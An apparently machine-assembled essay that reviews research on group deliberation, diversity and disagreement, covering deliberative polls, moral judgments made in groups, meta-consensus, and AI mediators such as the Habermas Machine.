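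Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found in computer simulations that the best way to arrange people in a problem-solving network may depend on how they differ. Putting people with different abilities together worked best in both the short and long run. But when people differed in what they knew, clustering those with similar knowledge worked best in the long run, because it kept the population as a whole diverse.

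### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a varied team of problem-solvers could outperform a team of the best individual problem-solvers. In their simulation, 2,000 points on a circle each have a random value, and the task is to find the highest. A problem-solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. One with the list 12, 4, 13 checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4, then 13, and repeats this until none of its steps leads to a higher value. Problem-solvers in a team take turns, each starting from the best point found so far. A team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten that scored highest alone. Hong and Page argued that the top ten did worse because they were so similar that they got stuck at the same points.

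They also offered a theorem, which Page later described as being as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* argues that the theorem is false as stated, because it overlooks cases where two points have the same value, and trivial once corrected. It assumes that no problem-solver always succeeds alone, that all of them together always succeed, and that extra copies of the same one add nothing. Suppose there are six kinds of problem-solver. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds and so succeed. The best fifty out of 10,000 drawn at random will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind, which sometimes fails. The random group therefore does better, but this has no bearing on whom a company should hire, because people are not identical copies and ten of them can divide up the work.

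This seems decisive against the theorem as an argument about human teams. Romaniega (2023) extends the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem in a defence of democracy.

The simulation holds up better. Thompson reproduced its result but attributes it to randomness, since teams that were as diverse as possible did worse than typical random ones. However, she used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares lists place by place. It counts 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. Her test shows that this measure is poor, but not that differences in how team members search are irrelevant. Both lists were among her ten best problem-solvers, which supports Hong and Page's explanation. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a more cautious version of the claim, in which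 random teams tend to be more varied than expert ones if the problem has many misleading peaks and many possible ways to search.

### What could "error" mean for values?

All these results depend on there being a right answer, or at least agreement about which answers are better. Hong and Page's problem-solvers search in different ways but always agree about which solution is better, whereas people who disagree about values often do not.

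A moral realist could define error as distance from the moral truth. Condorcet's theorem would then apply to moral questions, but only if people were right more often than wrong and made their mistakes independently. Nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check the first condition against, and people who grew up in the same culture probably make many of the same mistakes.

On some anti-realist views, each person may have a different target, depending on where reflection would lead her. Suppose one person gives a value 30 points out of 100 and another gives it 70, but after reflection they would settle on 20 and 80. If they talk and agree on 50, each one's squared error rises from 100 to 900. Neither has learned anything about what they value, though the compromise may still be the fairest way for them to live together.

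The diversity prediction theorem can't show that a group's average value is a good one, because it holds whatever number one treats as the truth. If the true value in the first example were 200, the members' average squared error would be 10,467 and the crowd's would be 10,000. The crowd's error would still be 467 lower, although everyone was badly wrong. Similarly, when people converge on their average, their average squared error falls whatever the true value is. Often there is no meaningful average. If half of a hospital's ethics committee thinks doctors must never help a patient to die, and the other half thinks they must respect any competent request, the midpoint is a policy that neither side's reasons support.

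The findings about spread and influence still apply, since researchers can measure both without knowing the right answer. People who see one another's opinions will probably still converge and become more confident. Lorenz and colleagues expected herding to be even stronger where no correct answer exists. A group's final position will still depend on who is stubborn or talkative. It may be impossible to tell whether such a person led the group towards better or worse values, but the other members have reason to object if their shared values depend on who spoke most.

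People can also follow the same order of steps for values if they change the last one. They can write down what they value and why, discuss it in separate small groups, and then compare the groups' positions without averaging them. An average would hide the disagreement, whereas a list of positions and reasons gives people something to return to if they later decide they settled the question too soon.

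## What happens to disagreement in organised public deliberation?

Governments, universities and companies already organise public discussions in roughly this order, starting with private judgments and then moving to small groups. Researchers know most about the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again.

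### How the discussions work

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps. Participants fill in a questionnaire before seeing any material, then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with different views has checked. The organisers divide them at random into groups of about a dozen. Trained moderators, who keep their own views to themselves, take each group through the arguments in the briefing and ask for others. The groups also agree on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another. After a weekend alternating between small groups and expert panels, everyone privately fills in the questionnaire again.

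These steps address problems of ordinary discussion. Random selection and random grouping bring together people with different views, so the arguments they hear are less likely to favour one side. The briefing and the experts add arguments that the group might miss, and the moderator restrains confident speakers. Participants are also under less pressure to conform because they answer privately and make no joint decision.

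A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly chosen people, but they usually meet over several weekends and make a joint recommendation. About 160 people took part in the first modern one, which considered electoral law in the Canadian province of British Columbia in 2004. According to *Impacts of citizens' assemblies*, organisers around the world have since convened more than 700 mini-publics, the general name for such gatherings. Members of an assembly have more time to examine the alternatives, but they are also more likely to go along with an emerging majority because they have to make a recommendation together. Most of the detailed evidence about disagreement comes from polls, so it may understate how much assemblies narrow it.

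### Twenty-one deliberative polls

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for three ways social pressure might distort a discussion. They had data on 372 small groups from 21 polls, 11 of them in the United States and five in Britain. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. The table shows the results, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

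| | Definition | Average size | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Fall in the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the group's opinions | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the initial average of its advantaged members | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7–48.5% |

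A negative number means that groups became slightly more moderate on average. The advantaged members were men, people with more education than the typical participant, and people with higher incomes. Domination is shown as a range because Luskin and colleagues calculated it separately for each kind of advantage and for all three together.

These effects are tiny. In a group of twenty people spread fairly evenly between 0.2 and 1, the standard deviation falls by 0.015 if one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9. That is already more than the average homogenization in the polls. Yet the average participant changed position by about a fifth of the scale on each issue.

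To explain this, Luskin and colleagues argue that outside forces had shaped people's opinions before they arrived. Like-minded friends and one-sided news push some people towards the extremes, while others stay near the middle because they have hardly thought about the issue. If deliberation brings people closer to the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and time to think, it should move the first group towards the middle and the second away from it. If the outside forces are about equally strong, members of a deliberating group should become more alike about half the time and less alike the other half, which is close to what happened.

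This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because nobody can observe what people would think with unlimited information. Averages near zero could also mean that people changed their minds for many unrelated reasons. Luskin and colleagues also suggest judging methods of deliberation partly by how little homogenization, polarization and domination they produce. That standard could penalise a group for learning. If its members all discover that a policy would not work, their views will rightly become more alike, and perhaps more extreme.

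Their measure of domination also leaves out individual influence. Suppose a talkative woman with little education and a low income wins over a whole group. The measure might count this as the opposite of domination, even though one person decided the outcome.

### America in One Room

The 21 polls covered subjects from health care to foreign policy, so we can learn little from their averages about what happens when two hostile camps meet. In September 2019, 526 American registered voters gathered in Dallas for America in One Room, an event held over a long weekend. A control group of 844 did not attend but answered essentially the same questions. Of the 47 proposals the participants considered, 26 sharply divided the parties, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10.

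By the end of the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat had moved closer together on 22 of those 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 of these changes as significant compared with the control group. The table gives average support for five of the proposals before and after the weekend.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
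| Repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

On each of these, both parties moved in the same direction, though Democrats hardly moved on health care, and the gap closed because one party moved further. On some other proposals the gap did not close. Republicans became slightly more opposed to the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, and the gap grew from about 4.6 points to 5.

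People who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. They could only move in that direction, and regression to the mean would have brought some of them back anyway, but they moved significantly more than similar people in the control group. Members of each party also warmed to the other party by 13 or 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while feelings in the control group hardly changed.

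Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups until after the 2020 presidential election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single left–right score. After ten months the participants had moved much of the way back to their original scores, and the comparison with the control group no longer showed a clear effect.

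Participants did seem to have become more engaged in politics. They followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. A year after the weekend, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The difference is surprisingly large, given that the effect on policy opinions had faded, and it may partly reflect who was willing to go to Dallas. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that dropouts had not changed how the two groups compared. Their statistical model, which accounted for people's initial views, including their opinions of both candidates, still underestimated support for Biden among participants whose policy views were slightly left of centre. But no such model can account for every difference between people who will give up a weekend to talk about politics and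 people who only fill in a survey.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't much matter if opinions later revert, since the purpose of a poll is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government wants advice, but less reassuring for anyone who hopes that deliberation teaches people something lasting. If opinions do revert, though, one weekend probably won't narrow people's outlook permanently.

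### More reshuffling, but not always more agreement

Goyal and colleagues studied two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The first, held in 32 countries in 2022, was about how to deal with bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. The second, held in four countries in 2023, was about generative AI. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The organisers randomly assigned other people to a control group, which answered the survey twice but did not deliberate.

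| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberated | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

People who deliberated converged on some questions and diverged on others, while the controls converged on nearly every question. On the typical question, the people who deliberated converged less than the controls in 2022 but more in 2023.

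The convergence among the controls casts doubt on even the slight homogenization in the 21 earlier polls, because Luskin and colleagues did not compare it with changes in control groups. Variance among the 2022 controls typically fell by 6.8%, which is equivalent to a fall of about 3.5% in the standard deviation. For a group with a standard deviation of 0.25, that would be a fall of about 0.009, or two thirds of the average homogenization in the earlier polls.

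Opinion mixing was more consistent. Kendall's tau was lower among people who deliberated than among controls on 97% of the 71 questions in 2022 and 93% of the 44 questions in 2023. But the difference was small. In 2022, 35% of pairs of participants swapped order between the two surveys among controls (tau 0.296), compared with about 38% among people who deliberated (tau 0.248). In 2023, the figures were 31% and 34%. Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened without deliberation.

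Goyal and colleagues think the extra reshuffling suggests that people reconsidered their views. However, they calculated tau across everyone in a poll, and conformity within small groups can also lower that figure. Suppose one group has members at 2 and 6, and another has members at 4 and 8. Everyone moves three quarters of the way to their own group's average, so the first group ends up at 3.5 and 4.5 and the second at 5.5 and 6.5. The person who started at 6 is now below the person who started at 4. One of the six pairs has swapped order, which gives a tau of 0.67, even though all four people simply conformed. Calculating tau within each small group would be a better test of whether people did more than conform.

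People with extreme opinions also moderated slightly more if they deliberated. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly a high first answer predicted a lower second answer, and a low first answer a higher one. If people answered at random both times, this measure would be about 0.71. In 2022 it was 0.59 among people who deliberated and 0.58 among controls, so deliberation explained almost none of the apparent moderation. The difference was a little larger in 2023, when the measure was 0.56 among people who deliberated and 0.53 among controls.

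### Which arguments moved people?

Goyal and colleagues analysed transcripts of a third event to find out what changed people's minds. At this event, held in 2021, 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed eight proposals. An AI model rated 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, whether they backed up their point with examples or anecdotes, and whether they introduced new ideas.

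Groups that spoke more favourably about a proposal moved towards it. Each extra point in a group's average statement, on a scale of 0 (opposition), 1 (neutrality) and 2 (support), was associated with a rise of 1.6 points out of 10 in its average opinion. Even among people who said nothing about the proposal, the rise was about 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups that gave more justification. In groups one point above average on the five-point justification scale, the rise was about 2.1 points instead of 1.6. Novelty made no statistically significant difference.

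If people were only following the majority, how well anyone justified their views shouldn't have mattered. The correlation is some evidence of learning, but it doesn't establish cause, and the event had no control group. Some people may have changed their minds after reading the briefing, then spoken in favour of their new view. Looking only at those who stayed silent reduces this problem but does not remove it, since they had read the same briefing and heard the same experts.

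The difference between justification and novelty is also uncertain, because the estimate for novelty is imprecise. The data are consistent with novelty strengthening the link almost as much as justification seems to. The AI model's ratings are another source of error, though people would not necessarily do better. When four graduate students rated 40 of the statements for support or opposition, all four agreed on only 15. In 94% of comparisons, the model was at least as close to the students' consensus as an individual student was.

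### What makes discussion depolarize?

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies of discussions that ranged from less than an hour in a classroom to several weekends in an assembly. Discussion reduced polarization in 31 of the studies and increased it in 29. The results depended on the kind of discussion, as the table shows. The remaining studies in each row were inconclusive.

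| | Number of studies | Polarization fell | Polarization rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | 42 | 55% | 26% |
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 27% | 64% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 52% | 24% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 16% | 56% |
| Face to face | 51 | 41% | 31% |
| Online | 14 | 36% | 43% |

The review concludes that discussions tend to reduce polarization when they follow the norms of deliberative democracy, and to increase it when they don't. The pattern fits what we know about one-sided arguments, but it doesn't prove that any particular norm makes the difference, because organisers who provide a facilitator often provide mixed groups and balanced information too. Few studies measured how well people deliberated, and the percentages count studies without considering how large or reliable each one was.

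Political scientists reported that polarization fell in 59% of their studies, while social psychologists reported this in only 16% of theirs. Researchers in each field may be more likely to publish what their colleagues expect. They may also be measuring different things, because some define polarization as a group becoming more extreme and others as people moving apart. Caluwaerts and colleagues also warn that facilitators may convey what the researchers hope to find.

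The best evidence comes from experiments that vary one thing at random. In the Finnish experiment on attitudes to a linguistic minority, like-minded groups polarized when they talked freely but not when they followed deliberative norms. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021), in *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization*, measured how the make-up of randomly assigned groups affected members' views when they discussed American fiscal policy. Their results did not fit the law of group polarization.

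These experiments still leave several explanations open, because deliberative norms combine several rules and a group's make-up affects both the arguments people hear and whom they might want to please. Information alone doesn't seem to be enough. In earlier polls cited by Fishkin and colleagues, people who were given information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), a comparison of 22 mini-publics, found that people reasoned better together when they began with group-building activities and then had a long time to deliberate. That may be because trust makes people more willing to listen, but it may also make it harder for them to disagree.

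Of the 67 studies in the review that found an effect, only 47 offered an explanation for it, and very few tested one. Smets and Isernia, who studied a poll of European Union citizens called Europolis, note that researchers know much more about whether deliberation changes attitudes than about how it does so. Testing every combination of six features, each present or absent, would be expensive because it would take 64 designs with many groups each. But researchers could learn a lot from just four designs, in which people get the briefing, the discussion, both or neither.

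### Who takes part, and who sets the agenda?

Critics of mini-publics point out that even a random sample contains only people who accept the invitation. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that men, young people, people with less education and people with little interest in the topic are especially likely to be missing. Their absence makes it harder to say what the whole public would think after deliberating. It matters less for the finding that deliberation changed the people who came, provided the controls were equally willing to come. Random assignment helps ensure this in the two Meta polls. But Goyal and colleagues could analyse only those who completed both surveys, and people who sit through hours of discussion may differ from people who only answer a second questionnaire.

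The organisers' influence is harder to deal with. *Changing hats* (2014), a report by Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, says that those who commission and design deliberation have "enormous influence" over its quality and a particular responsibility to address bias. More than 90% of participants in America in One Room strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but they would have found it harder to notice a slant in the briefing or a missing alternative.

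Opinions in Dallas moved left overall on four of the five subjects but right on the economy. This makes it less likely that the organisers had tilted everything in one political direction. But balance between two sides doesn't ensure that a group considers all the serious options. The agenda of the 2022 Meta poll on virtual worlds included recording video, detecting abusive speech automatically, and using visible or invisible moderators. It had no obvious place for the view that companies should not run these worlds at all. Answers can vary widely on every scale in a survey even when the survey covers a narrow range of options.

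A third weakness is that in 71 of the 80 studies in the review, researchers measured the effect only immediately after the discussion. That can be misleading. In America in One Room, opinions moved a long way in a weekend and then largely moved back.

### Did anyone's values change?

Nearly all these studies measured policy opinions, which can change while values stay the same. For example, Democrats in Dallas who turned against a $15 national minimum wage were worried about places with lower wages and prices, and may have cared about poor workers as much as before.

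Republicans' change of view on immigration is harder to interpret. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and these people's experiences came up in the discussions. A Republican whose view softened after hearing about them may have learned how deportation affects families, or come to care more about those families. Answers to a question about whether to deport people don't show which of these happened.

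Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked more directly at values. In a small sample of results from deliberative polls, they found that participants tended to move towards more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. This could mean that deliberation narrows values by favouring one outlook, or that people who hear from a wider range of fellow citizens have good reason to give those citizens more weight. But the strongest shifts were on factual statements, so the apparent change in values may largely have been a change in factual beliefs.

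Researchers could test this in future polls by asking participants, before and after deliberation, which considerations matter most to them and which policies they support. They could also ask participants both times to make the best case for a position they reject. If participants do this better after deliberating, the discussion has left them able to consider the alternative, even if it has made their own opinions more alike.

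## Do groups reason differently about moral questions than about facts?

In most experiments on group discussion, people estimate a quantity, choose a candidate or rate a policy. Moral questions differ from these tasks in ways that might change the effects of discussion.

Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that one member with the right answer can often win over a group if she can demonstrate that it is right, as in mathematics, but that groups tend to follow the majority on matters of judgment.

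People also build their identities around moral views. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) discusses disputes over issues like abortion and the circumcision of children. People on each side may feel personally threatened by the other side's view and distrust the sources their opponents rely on, so new facts may not help. Some of these disputes continue even among well-meaning people with plenty of time.

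Compromise can also be harder on moral questions. Two people who estimate a weight at 80 and 120 kilograms give up little by settling on 100. But someone who thinks a practice violates human rights may refuse to accept half as much of it in exchange for something else. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for values that people refuse to trade.

Yet people seem to agree on moral questions more often than they expect to. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, had pairs try to agree face to face on how right or wrong something was. The pairs succeeded more often than other participants predicted when imagining the same conversations.

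### Who brings a divided group together?

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. They used almost the same design as in their earlier crowd experiment on factual questions. In one scenario, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. Another was about abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. Participants rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating or record that they could not. In Buenos Aires, everyone then gave another private rating.

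Between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. People near the middle of the scale were usually less confident, but 29% of those who chose 5 rated their confidence at 8 or higher. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays". Groups were more likely to agree when the middle member was confident and the members with more extreme views were not. The middle member also had the most influence on the joint rating, especially if confident.

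One explanation is that the middle member mediates between the others, and another is that the majority wins. If the majority wins, a group whose members start at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than one whose members start at 0, 5 and 10, because two of its members nearly agree already. If the middle member mediates, the second group should agree more easily. Evenly spaced groups did agree somewhat more often, which fits mediation, but this may simply be because no member has to move as far to reach the middle member's position. The longest move is five points in the second group and nine in the first. The findings about confidence are better evidence of mediation, since these distances don't explain them.

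In groups that reached agreement, the private ratings that members at one extreme gave afterward reflected the views of members at the other extreme. Each additional point in one person's initial rating was associated with a final rating about a third of a point higher from the person at the opposite extreme. Groups that failed to agree showed no such link, which suggests that people in the groups that agreed did more than go along in public. However, the researchers could not control which groups agreed, and people who are easy to persuade may be more likely both to reach agreement and to change their minds.

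The groups' average private rating became more extreme in 41% of debates and less extreme in 43%, and the moves towards the middle were larger, so the groups did not generally polarize. Adopting the middle member's view can make a group more extreme. For example, a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3, which rises to 9 if everyone adopts the middle member's view.

We don't know why the confident people in the middle were confident. Someone might choose 5 on the abortion question because she has weighed both sides, or because she is sure it is none of her business. The first could explain each side to the other, but the second might make the others feel that the question isn't worth arguing about.

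### Other people's certainty

Other people's confidence can change moral judgments even when nobody offers an argument. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. In one, a person wondered whether it was wrong not to tell a partner about being a millionaire. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how sure they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how many users on each side sounded certain, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again.

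| | Control | Certainty only | Agreement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their verdict or became less sure | 5.3% | 10.6% | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Kept their verdict and became surer, among those not already completely sure | 8.6% | 25.6% | 25.9% | 20.9% |

People who saw only how certain others were tended to move towards a side when its supporters sounded more certain. When people could also see how many users agreed with them, their opponents' certainty no longer had a clear effect, but their own side's certainty still made them less likely to waver. People in the minority held firm more often if their side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority resist pressure but could also stop people from noticing that they are wrong.

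These participants saw no arguments, so some of the change researchers observe after moral discussions may come just from learning what others think.

### Are groups more utilitarian?

In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, Keshmirian (2021) reports two experiments, run with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, that compared utilitarian judgments by groups and individuals. A judgment is utilitarian here if it accepts breaking a moral rule for a greater overall benefit. In one scenario, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because revealing it would ruin a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Participants first rated privately, from 1 to 7, how acceptable such decisions were. Groups, mostly of four or five people, then discussed each scenario for up to three minutes and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated the decisions privately again.

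In the first experiment, 73 people met face to face. Their average rating rose from about 4.0 when they judged alone to 4.25 when they judged together, then fell back to roughly its starting level. In the second, 70 people met online, and the average rose from 3.87 to 4.11, then fell to 4.01.

Keshmirian concludes that the shift did not last once people gave private ratings again. The face-to-face results support this, but the online results are less clear. Online, the final private ratings did not differ significantly from either the first ratings or the group's, and more than half of the average rise remained. The averages also don't show whether people's private ratings moved closer together, as they did in Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory's experiment.

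Later research raises doubts about whether the shift is utilitarian. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and then alone again. For both the utilitarian option and the one that followed the moral rule, they rated how acceptable and how morally required it was. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had, rather than shifting towards the utilitarian one. They also moved towards the view most of their members already held, and this time people's later private judgments changed as well.

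This could explain the earlier result, because Keshmirian's participants rated only how acceptable it was to break the rule. A group that became more permissive about everything would therefore have looked more utilitarian. Becoming more permissive would also be a kind of narrowing. If one member thinks the journalist must publish and another thinks she must keep quiet, they may agree that either choice is acceptable. That permits more actions, but it leaves out both members' belief that the journalist has a duty.

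The evidence is mixed, because *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* did find a utilitarian shift. The researchers used a statistical model to test whether groups cared more about consequences, cared less about moral rules, or were less reluctant to act. The results supported only the first explanation. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian reported a similar shift among AI models that discuss dilemmas together.

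### Better reasoning or less responsibility?

If groups become more willing to break a rule for the greater good, discussion may have improved their reasoning. Members hear more arguments than they would alone, and in several experiments people gave more utilitarian answers when they thought more carefully. But people may also find it easier to approve of something disturbing in a group, because no one person is responsible for the decision. Keshmirian cites research in which people lied more in groups and said they did so because they felt less responsible, not because they wanted to help the others.

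Better reasoning here means responding better to the reasons for and against an action. It doesn't mean reaching a utilitarian conclusion, since careful people may conclude that some acts are wrong no matter how much good results.

Keshmirian favours an explanation close to relief from responsibility, in which being in a group makes breaking a rule less stressful. In the online experiment, people reported less anxiety after judging together than after judging alone. But they reported even less anxiety after the final private round, when their ratings were no more utilitarian than the group's. If lower anxiety caused utilitarian judgments, those ratings should have been the most utilitarian. Anxiety may have fallen just because people were getting used to the task.

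Keshmirian also argues that the shift would have lasted if people had been persuaded. Its fading is some evidence against persuasion, but it isn't decisive. Participants in America in One Room heard many arguments, yet much of their change of opinion had disappeared ten months later. A change can also last because people adopted their group's view without examining it.

The finding that groups care more about consequences, but no less about rules, counts against relief from responsibility as an explanation, but it doesn't show that groups reason better. It is easy to say in a short discussion that five lives are worth more than one, but it takes longer to explain why one person's death should not be a means to save others. Groups might then favour consequences because that side is easier to argue for, which is also why mock juries favoured higher damages.

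An experiment could separate the explanations by varying arguments and responsibility independently. Some people would read a group's arguments but decide alone. Others would see no arguments but know that their judgment would only be part of a joint decision. A third set would have both, and a fourth neither. If arguments alone produced the shift, and it carried over to new dilemmas weeks later, that would favour better reasoning. If the shift appeared when people shared responsibility, and disappeared when each had to sign and defend the decision, that would favour relief.

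The experiment should also include cases where breaking the rule does more harm than good. People who reason better about consequences should reject breaking the rule in these cases more firmly, while people who merely feel less responsible may find it easier to accept.

### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Discussion can also help people who never agree on an answer. They may still come to agree on which values and options are legitimate and what the dispute is about, which the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call meta-consensus. In Northern Ireland, for example, people who identify as British and people who identify as Irish might accept that the other side's concern for its identity is valid without sharing that concern.

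In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) tried to measure something similar in 19 deliberative forums. One was a citizens' jury on what to do about a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about the road's effects on the reef, tourism and access to remote areas, and ranked five options, from closing the road to covering it with bitumen. The researchers then compared every pair of participants. A pair is consistent if the two people agree about the statements to about the same degree as they agree about the ranking.

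Consistency rose in the vast majority of forums. This is encouraging because people's disagreements about what to do increasingly matched their disagreements about what matters. But a group whose members all gave identical answers would also be perfectly consistent, so interpreting consistency also requires a measure of diversity.

### How a shared dimension can settle a vote

Agreement about the structure of a dispute can also solve a problem with majority voting. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) uses the example of a society that could ban religious schools, allow private ones, or pay for them with public money. Suppose three people rank these options as follows.

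| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Private | Public | Wants as little religious education as possible |
| B | Private | Public | Ban | Wants religious schools, preferably without state control |
| C | Public | Ban | Private | Thinks religious schools should be open to everyone or to no one |

A and C prefer a ban to private schools. A and B prefer private schools to public funding. But B and C prefer public funding to a ban. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

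Now suppose the three discuss the question and all come to see it as a question of how widely available religious education should be. The options then run from a ban, through private schools, to public funding. A's and B's rankings already fit this order, but C prefers both ends to the middle. If C adopts the shared view, she will rank private schools second and a ban third.

The cycle then disappears. B and C prefer private schools to a ban, and A and B prefer them to public funding, so private schools win whatever the order of the votes. The three people still have different first choices, but their preferences are now single-peaked, which means the options can be lined up so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. When an odd number of people have strict preferences of this kind, the middle person's favourite beats every other option.

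*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation has this effect, using 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. It measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the example above, that share is two thirds before the discussion and 100% afterwards.

On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, but hardly changed on the three that had received the most, including the future of the British monarchy. It rose by 15 points among people who did well on factual questions at the end, and by 5 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, although better-informed people may also have been better at copying the rankings of politicians they supported.

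After discussion, agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Discussion could thus make a disagreement more orderly without reducing it.

Most of the issues were about policy, but in three of the Texas polls people also ranked broader goals, such as low cost, protecting the environment and meeting everyone's basic needs. These goals are closer to values, and the share of rankings that fitted one line rose by about 12 points. None of the issues was as bitterly contested as abortion, so the results may not apply to the disputes where orderly disagreement would help most.

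### What doesn't fit on the line

Ottonelli and Porello argue that agreeing on one dimension is much more demanding than it sounds and leaves little room for pluralism. In the example, C preferred a ban over private schools because she cared about equality, not because she was confused. A line that measures only the availability of religious education leaves out equality, so the group solved its voting problem by getting her to disregard that value.

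This need not happen every time, and rankings alone can't show whether a group has lost a value. People can fit the same line for different reasons. One person might support public funding because she is religious, and another because she wants parents to have more choice. Discussion may also lead someone to drop a concern because it rested on a mistake. If C learned that private religious schools in her country charge no fees, she might stop objecting to them even though she cared about equality as much as before.

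Meta-consensus on values requires less of people than agreement on a single dimension does. A and B can accept that C's concern for equality is legitimate without ranking the options as she does, and she can keep her original ranking. They may then have to leave the cycle unresolved or look for an option that none of them had considered, such as allowing private religious schools only if they offer free places to poor families.

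## Do AI mediators and AI delegates keep minority views alive?

A group that can't agree on any of its options may need a new one. An AI system can help by drafting many proposals and estimating how each member would rank them. An AI mediator summarises, rephrases or steers a discussion among people, while an AI delegate takes part in the discussion on a person's behalf. Either could help people be heard when a talkative majority would ignore them, but it could also leave their views out of the result without their noticing.

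### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in 2024. Each person in a group of up to five writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the group members never talk to one another directly.

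A language model then drafts a set of statements, perhaps 32, that might express what the group has in common. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system converts these predictions into rankings and combines them as in an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular.

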